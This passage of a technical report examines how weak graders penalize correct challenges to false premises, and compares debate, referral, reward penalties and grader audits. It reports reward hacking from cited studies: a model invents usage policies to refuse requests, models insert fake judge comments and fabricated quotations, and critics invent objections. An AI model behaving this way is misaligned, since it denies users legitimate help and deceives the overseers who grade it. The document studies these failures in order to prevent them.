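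Withholding documents does the same for a supervisor. The strong model and the grader can be identical except that only the strong model has the citator entry. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) used half of this arrangement. It gave the answering model a short, reviewed passage of facts, and the model was then nearly always right. But its judges followed a rubric that rewarded replies for reinforcing the user's belief, so the setup is closer to a supervisor who prefers agreement than to one who doesn't know the truth. Supplying the passage can also make the correction easier to find than it would be in the model's memory.

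The weakness of this method is that a grader without a document may realize that it doesn't know whether the premise is true, while the supervisor in this report often believes it. A prompt can tell a grader to assume that the Court overruled a decision, but the grader may treat that as an instruction to play along. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a model given false facts sometimes wrote "the provided facts state that..." before using them. The researchers then rewarded it for acting as though the facts were true without mentioning where they came from. Each doubling of the number of distinct training facts raised the model's belief in facts outside the training set by roughly the same amount. A grader trained this way could keep its general skill and still be confidently wrong about premises the experimenter chooses.

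At the other extreme, a formula can replace the supervisor. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) did this in a task where a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and approving it earned the evaluator's "suggestibility" score, between 0 and 1.5, so the most suggestible evaluators rewarded approving an error more than rejecting it. A formula lets researchers set the reward gap exactly, but it can't read evidence or be persuaded by a false proof.

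People with limited time are the most realistic supervisors but also the most expensive, so a practical compromise is to collect a few hundred grades from them and check the simulated supervisor against those.

### Establishing the truth and scoring the replies

The test needs a source of truth that is not used in training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) uses a "hidden anchor", an independent check of each final answer that never appears in a prompt or contributes to the reward. For false premises, the check could be a calculation, a citator or agreement between experts.

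A stronger LLM judge is a risky substitute. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated a large model as the "gold-standard" judge and used its grades to train smaller judges, which then trained other models. One small Llama model learned to refuse requests by claiming they broke a usage policy it had invented, then to add an assessment praising the refusal. The large judge gave these replies high scores. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing. A judge that accepts a made-up objection might also accept a made-up premise challenge, and the experiment would then count unwarranted challenges as correct.

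Judges can still do most of the labelling if people check a sample. Yue and Vance had three crowd-workers label each of 200 answers that their Claude Sonnet judge had audited. The workers agreed with the judge on 93% of the answers they could settle. Sonnet was also one of the graders under test, so Yue and Vance repeated some comparisons using only the answer key.

The researchers should decide how to count mixed replies before training begins. The main count should include every reply that says the premise is false, even in a footnote. They should separately record where the correction appears, whether its reason is right, and whether the reply goes on to assert the premise anyway. If a copy trained with a blind grader had only moved its corrections to the end, the main count would stay the same, but the separate record would show the change.

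Some replies will be hard to classify. Lachenmaier and colleagues told their annotators to mark each reply as clearly accepting the false presupposition, clearly rejecting it or unclear. If the blind grader's copy in the invented example gave 15 unclear replies as well as its 87 challenges, its challenge rate would be between 29% and 34%, depending on how many of the unclear replies were challenges.

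### How many premises and runs

With 300 premises, the 36-point effect in the invented example has a sampling error of about 7 points either way. That would be precise enough if every training run gave the same result, but runs can differ widely. Yue and Vance trained five Llama models with the same judge and settings, and the models refused anywhere from 10% to 68% of known capitals.

A range like that suggests a standard deviation of about 20 points between runs. The table shows how that would affect the difference between two graders, ignoring the smaller error from the choice of premises.

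| Runs per grader | 95% margin on the difference |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±45 points |
| 5 | ±29 points |
| 10 | ±19 points |

Three runs per grader could easily miss a 36-point effect, and five would barely be enough to detect it. Once there are a few hundred premises, adding more of the same kind would help little. Adding other kinds would show whether the model behaves the same way beyond a single type of claim, such as claims about court decisions.

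Ten runs for each of four graders makes 40 runs. Yue and Vance needed about three hours per run on one modest graphics processor, so the experiment would take about 120 hours at that rate. However, their models wrote at most 32 tokens per answer, and proofs or legal explanations would need many times more computing time.

A small pilot can show whether the full experiment is worth running. The blind grader scores the untrained model's replies, and the researchers check whether its rejections of correct challenges are concentrated in some kinds of premise. If they aren't, the training runs can't test the effect of a grader that misses particular kinds of false premise. Yue and Vance stopped their open-ended experiment at this stage for that reason.

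### From a simulated supervisor to a real one

The simulated supervisor should resemble real graders in which false premises it misses and how heavily it marks down challenges to them. Withholding documents from it can make it miss every false claim about case law, while real raters might catch 30% of them. The researchers could repeat the experiment with supervisors that catch a quarter, a half and three quarters of each kind of false premise. If copies still went silent when the supervisor's catch rate was well above the one-half threshold, they would probably be learning which individual premises it misses.

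A missing citator also gives the model a rule it can learn easily, because its boundaries are more regular than those of real ignorance. An experiment that withholds documents will therefore probably show more silence on the subjects the supervisor knows nothing about than ordinary raters would produce. It may also miss any silence that comes from predicting individual people's mistakes, because a model's training data contains far more about people than about an artificial grader.

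## Ways to stop correct challenges being penalized, and what they cost

A developer can try to fix the problem by changing the grader, the reply, the reward or the choice of training requests. Most of these remedies need someone who can establish that a premise is false. The rest tend to reward unwarranted challenges along with correct ones.

### Giving the grader the evidence

If a record settles the matter, the simplest remedy is to show it to the grader. Krumdick and colleagues found that good reference answers made judges much more reliable. But a reference answer written by someone who believed the false premise repeats the mistake, so for the overruling request the grader needs the citator entry rather than a reference answer that gives a year. If the grader has a search tool instead, they have to search for whether the Court overruled the decision, and someone who is sure that it did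 will search for why. The developer would probably have to require graders to check whether a premise is true whenever a model challenges it.

Debate has the models do part of this work. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. The debaters argued for three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn, and a tool marked each quotation that matched the story. In the comparison condition, consultancy, one model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

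| Judge | Accuracy without help | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments, debate became more accurate and consultancy less accurate. They caution that the results depend on verified quotations, because a debater with the wrong answer could otherwise make up a different story. A citator could verify claims about court decisions in the same way. But these judges had no strong reason to favour either answer beforehand, whereas a supervisor who has accepted a false premise already favours the wrong one.

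Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested judges like that. About half the judges began with a false general belief about a technology, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among human judges who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those in the consultancy group. The improvement under debate is encouraging but modest, since guessing would give 50% and the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and finished only nine above it. When the researchers combined the human judges' verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

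Language models did worse as judges. The researchers put the false belief in each judge's instructions, and the table shows how often those judges chose the right answer.

| Judge given a false belief | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

The judges may have kept their initial beliefs partly because their instructions told them what to believe. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that debate will correct an LLM judge that has accepted a false premise.

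A single message from a critic may also be enough, without a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model answered, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a judge decided whether the answer was right. In the three pairings where critics helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy and rejected right answers about as often. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and verdicts with and without the later rebuttals agreed 94–99% of the time. For the prime request, it would be enough for a critic to point out that 1681 = 41 × 41 and for the judge to do the multiplication, but a critic that shared the judge's misconception wouldn't help.

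Those experiments graded finished answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to get wrong answers approved, partly by inserting comments made to look like the judge's own. When they trained the same model to act as both solver and critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers.

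Debate training took more steps to reach its peak. It also needed a word limit, because critics without one won almost every case by writing at length. A limit of 150 words leaves room for a short counterexample such as "try n = 40", but not for a long argument against a claim in research mathematics.

The best format may depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), having two models work through their disagreement together beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judges but did slightly worse for stronger ones. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges sided with the debater who exploited a cognitive bias about 62% of the time. Adding more LLM judges helps little. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* (2026) was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

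### Leaving a case undecided or asking an expert

A supervisor who isn't sure can decline to grade. When Khan and colleagues dropped human judgments made with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy on them was 94%. The same cutoff helped less in experiments by Carro and colleagues, raising accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. Their stricter cutoff of 85% kept only 27.6% of the judgments, and a quarter of those were still wrong. A supervisor who is confident in a false premise will rarely decline to grade.

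The developer also has to drop the whole request from training, not just the challenge. If a challenge the supervisor can't judge gets a neutral score of 0.5 while the literal answer gets 1, training still favours the literal answer.

Supervisors could refer cases they are undecided about to an expert. Referring every case in which the model challenges the premise would be safer, because that doesn't depend on the supervisor having doubts. In the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 requests have false premises, and the model challenges 90% of those. With one reply per request, an expert would review 545 cases if the model also challenges 1% of true premises, or 925 if it challenges 5%.

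Training usually samples several replies to each request, so more requests would be referred to the expert, though the expert has to settle each premise only once. If eight replies were sampled independently, at least one would challenge the premise in about 1,230 requests at the lower rate and 3,700 at the higher one. A model's mistaken objections probably cluster on the same requests, which would make these numbers smaller.

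Referral works only while the model still objects, so it has to be in place from the start, before training can teach the model to stop objecting.

### Replies that a mistaken supervisor can still credit

Some results suggest that a model can make its challenge easier to accept by stating the evidence. In the pairings where critics helped, they gave judges something concrete to check, such as an input that made a program fail. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges who chose the wrong side of a debate most often did so because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

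However, a correct challenge may go unrewarded even when the evidence for it is good. Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train a critic to persuade their judge of the right verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. The same model learned to classify solutions accurately when trained to do that instead, so it could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy.

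Another option is a conditional answer, in which the model points out that the premise is false and then does the work that would follow if it were true. For the overruling request, the model could write that it finds no such overruling, then explain how lower courts would have to treat the decision if there had been one. A supervisor who believes the decision was overruled may still give credit for the explanation.

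Giving a conditional answer even partial credit lowers the detection threshold, from 50% to 33% with half credit and to 9% with 90% credit. But a supervisor who never detects the falsehood will still prefer the literal answer unless the conditional answer gets full credit.

No published experiment appears to have measured whether graders give conditional answers more credit than bare challenges. Judges in *QEDBENCH* gave refutations partial credit, but this is weak evidence because those judges could see that the theorem was false. Wording also matters because the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalized expressions of uncertainty. An answer that begins "The Court never overruled this decision, but if it had..." is probably less likely to be penalized than one that begins "I may be wrong, but...".

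Conditional answers also have drawbacks for users. Someone in a hurry may copy the explanation and leave out the warning. If supervisors reward conditional answers, a model may start adding "if this is correct" to every reply, and the phrase would not help users identify false premises. Some requests have no useful conditional answer. If a user asks why the Court overruled a case that it never overruled, any reasons the model gives will be made up.

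### Penalizing acceptance in the reward

A developer can leave the grades alone and correct the reward computed from them. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from making a model accept false premises more often than its base policy did. For requests with a false premise, it subtracts a penalty from the reward:

r_corr(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ(x) × A(x, y)

A(x, y) is 1 if the reply accepts the premise and 0 if it challenges it. Theorem 6 gives the size of the penalty:

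λ(x) = max{0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)}

As before, β is the optimization pressure, m₁ is the average value of e^(βr) for literal answers, and m₀ is the average for challenges. Of the policies that don't raise acceptance on the request, this correction produces the one closest to the policy ordinary training would have reached.

In the simplest case, every literal answer earns 0.8 and every challenge earns 0.2. The ratio m₁/m₀ is then e^(0.6β), so λ is 0.6 and both kinds of reply end up with a reward of 0.2. With this correction, a model that accepted the premise 40% of the time before training still does so afterwards, whereas without it the rate would rise to 69% at β = 2.

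When rewards vary, the penalty needed differs from the gap in average rewards. In the earlier example where 10% of challenges include a checked counterexample, the gap is 0.61, but the penalty needed is only 0.32 at β = 4 and zero at β = 12.

Calculating a penalty for every request would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all false-premise requests, chosen so that average acceptance doesn't rise. This penalty can do little to reduce acceptance of the false premises that supervisors miss most often. Suppose half the false premises are about case law, where supervisors detect 20%, and half are about arithmetic, where they detect 80%. The model initially accepts 40% of each. At β = 2, a penalty of only about 0.08 keeps the average at 40%, but the model then accepts 65% of the false premises about case law and 15% of those about arithmetic.

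The main difficulty is that the penalty applies only to requests known to contain a false premise, and a weak supervisor doesn't know which those are. A developer can apply it to requests whose premises experts have confirmed are false, but could simply reward correct challenges to those requests instead. The developer would be hoping that the effect spreads to premises no one has checked. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training, and they warn that a model may learn to exploit errors in whatever detector is used to identify agreement.

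An earlier method used the reward model's internal states as the detector. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on replies labelled sycophantic or not, then subtracted its score S from the original reward:

R̂ = R − λ × S

They tested it by comparing the model's feedback on 300 poems when the user said they liked the poem and when they said they disliked it. Choosing the best of up to 32 replies by the ordinary reward made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely, while choosing by the corrected reward made it follow that opinion less.

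That test used a poem, which has no false premise, so the probe didn't have to distinguish correct users from mistaken ones. A probe that detects agreement will also penalize agreement with true claims. And a reward model trained by weak supervisors may contain no sign that a premise is false. Papadatos and Freedman also mention that probes can be brittle. They used the probe only to choose among finished replies, whereas reinforcement learning would give the model many chances to find wording that the probe misjudges.

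The developer could instead use the stronger model to detect false premises, either with a probe like the one for Minerva-7B or by taking the model's own majority verdict on each premise. Neither method depends on the supervisor, but both would repeat the model's mistakes. If a probe flagged 75% of false premises and 20% of true ones, then out of 10,000 requests with 500 false premises, it would correctly flag 375 and wrongly flag 1,900, so only 16% of the penalties would be deserved. Steering the finished model towards corrections avoids changing the reward, but it also makes the model challenge some true premises, and it lowered one model's general accuracy.

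### Auditing the grader before training

Before spending money on any of these remedies, a developer can find out where the grader fails without doing any training runs. The developer collects challenges that experts have confirmed as correct, has the grader score them under the instructions it will use in training, and counts how many it rejects for each kind of premise.

The grader should also score literal answers to the same requests, because a literal answer can still score higher than a challenge the grader accepts. Shapira and colleagues' comparison of agreeing and correcting replies is a good model for this. The set should include unwarranted challenges to true premises, because a grader that approves every objection would otherwise pass.

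*Knowing but Not Correcting* offers a starting list of the kinds of false premise. Its 300 premises include 88 false attributions, 83 false events, 69 false timelines, 65 false figures, 62 false causes and 48 false identities, and a premise can belong to more than one kind. Groups of this size are large enough to find severe failures but too small to rank the kinds. If a grader rejected 65% of the challenges in a group of 48, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way, so the true rate could be little more than half. A developer would also want to divide the premises by subject, since a grader may know the dates of product launches but not of court decisions.

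When the grader rejects most correct challenges to a particular kind of premise, the developer can add references, refer cases to experts or leave the requests out of training, then repeat the audit to see whether the remedy helped. If the remedy is a critic, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests also checking whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

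An audit can reveal only failures that someone else can recognize, and experts who share the misconception will not supply the correct challenge. The developer should also repeat the audit during training, using replies from the current model, because a judge can become less reliable as the model learns what the judge accepts. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

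### Invented objections

A developer who can't tell which premises are false could reward every challenge. Suppose 500 of 10,000 requests have false premises, and the supervisor misses all of them. The supervisor scores each literal answer 1 and each challenge 0, and the developer adds a bonus to the score of every challenge. Before training, the model challenges 60% of false premises and 1% of true ones. The table shows the result of training at β = 2.

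| Bonus for any challenge | False premises challenged, of 500 | True premises challenged, of 9,500 | Share of challenges that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 13 | 87% |
| 1 | 300 | 95 | 76% |
| 2 | 459 | 660 | 41% |
| 3 | 494 | 3,377 | 13% |

A bonus of 1 cancels the supervisor's penalty and leaves the model unchanged. With a bonus of 2, the model corrects 159 more false premises but also wrongly challenges 565 more sound requests. If leaving a false premise uncorrected does four times as much harm as an unwarranted challenge, the two bonuses do about equal harm. A bonus of 3 does roughly twice as much harm as no bonus.

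The bonus can't do better than this because it multiplies the odds of a challenge by the same factor for true and false premises. The model becomes more willing to object but no better at recognizing errors. If the supervisor detects some of the false premises, their grades separate true premises from false ones a little, and the trade-off improves.

The calculation assumes that the model objects only in ways it already did, but training can also teach it to invent objections. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic, one trick it learned was to declare a problem flawed, which was associated with high rewards for wrong answers. Critics learned to complain about ambiguous wording, such as whether the numbers in a problem were real or complex. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics fabricated quotations, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and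 easily swayed the judge. An instruction to confirm correct solutions did not change what the critics learned.

By contrast, the critics in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* were not trained as critics, and they erred mostly by approving wrong answers. The models and tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that critics invent objections largely because they are rewarded for successful ones. A developer who rewards premise challenges in the same way should expect some to be invented.

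Unwarranted challenges don't have to rise when the grader knows which premises are false. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on questions with both true and false premises. After training, when the model judged a premise false, it was right 86.2% of the time, up from 84.0%. The paper doesn't directly report how often the model wrongly objected to true premises, but its other figures fit a test set split evenly between true and false. If the split was even, the model flagged about 70% of false premises after training, up from 64%, and about 11% of true ones, down from 12%. These changes are small compared with the reported uncertainty, so the safest conclusion is that training caused no visible rise in unwarranted challenges.

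If only 5% of premises were false, about 25% of the model's challenges would be correct at the same rates. The two models that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on drug names also refused some valid requests. Both experiments used training data written by people who knew the right answers, so neither measures what happens when a weak supervisor rewards challenges.

Developers who train against false premises should therefore also report mistakes on true premises. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) found that models answering questions about images wrongly corrected true premises on about 1% of turns. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a model built to run on personal devices made up answers to 69.1% of questions with false premises but refused only 0.7% of answerable ones. Training could reduce the rate of made-up answers, but if the model then objected to even 5% of sound requests, most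 users would notice those objections more often than the corrections of false premises.
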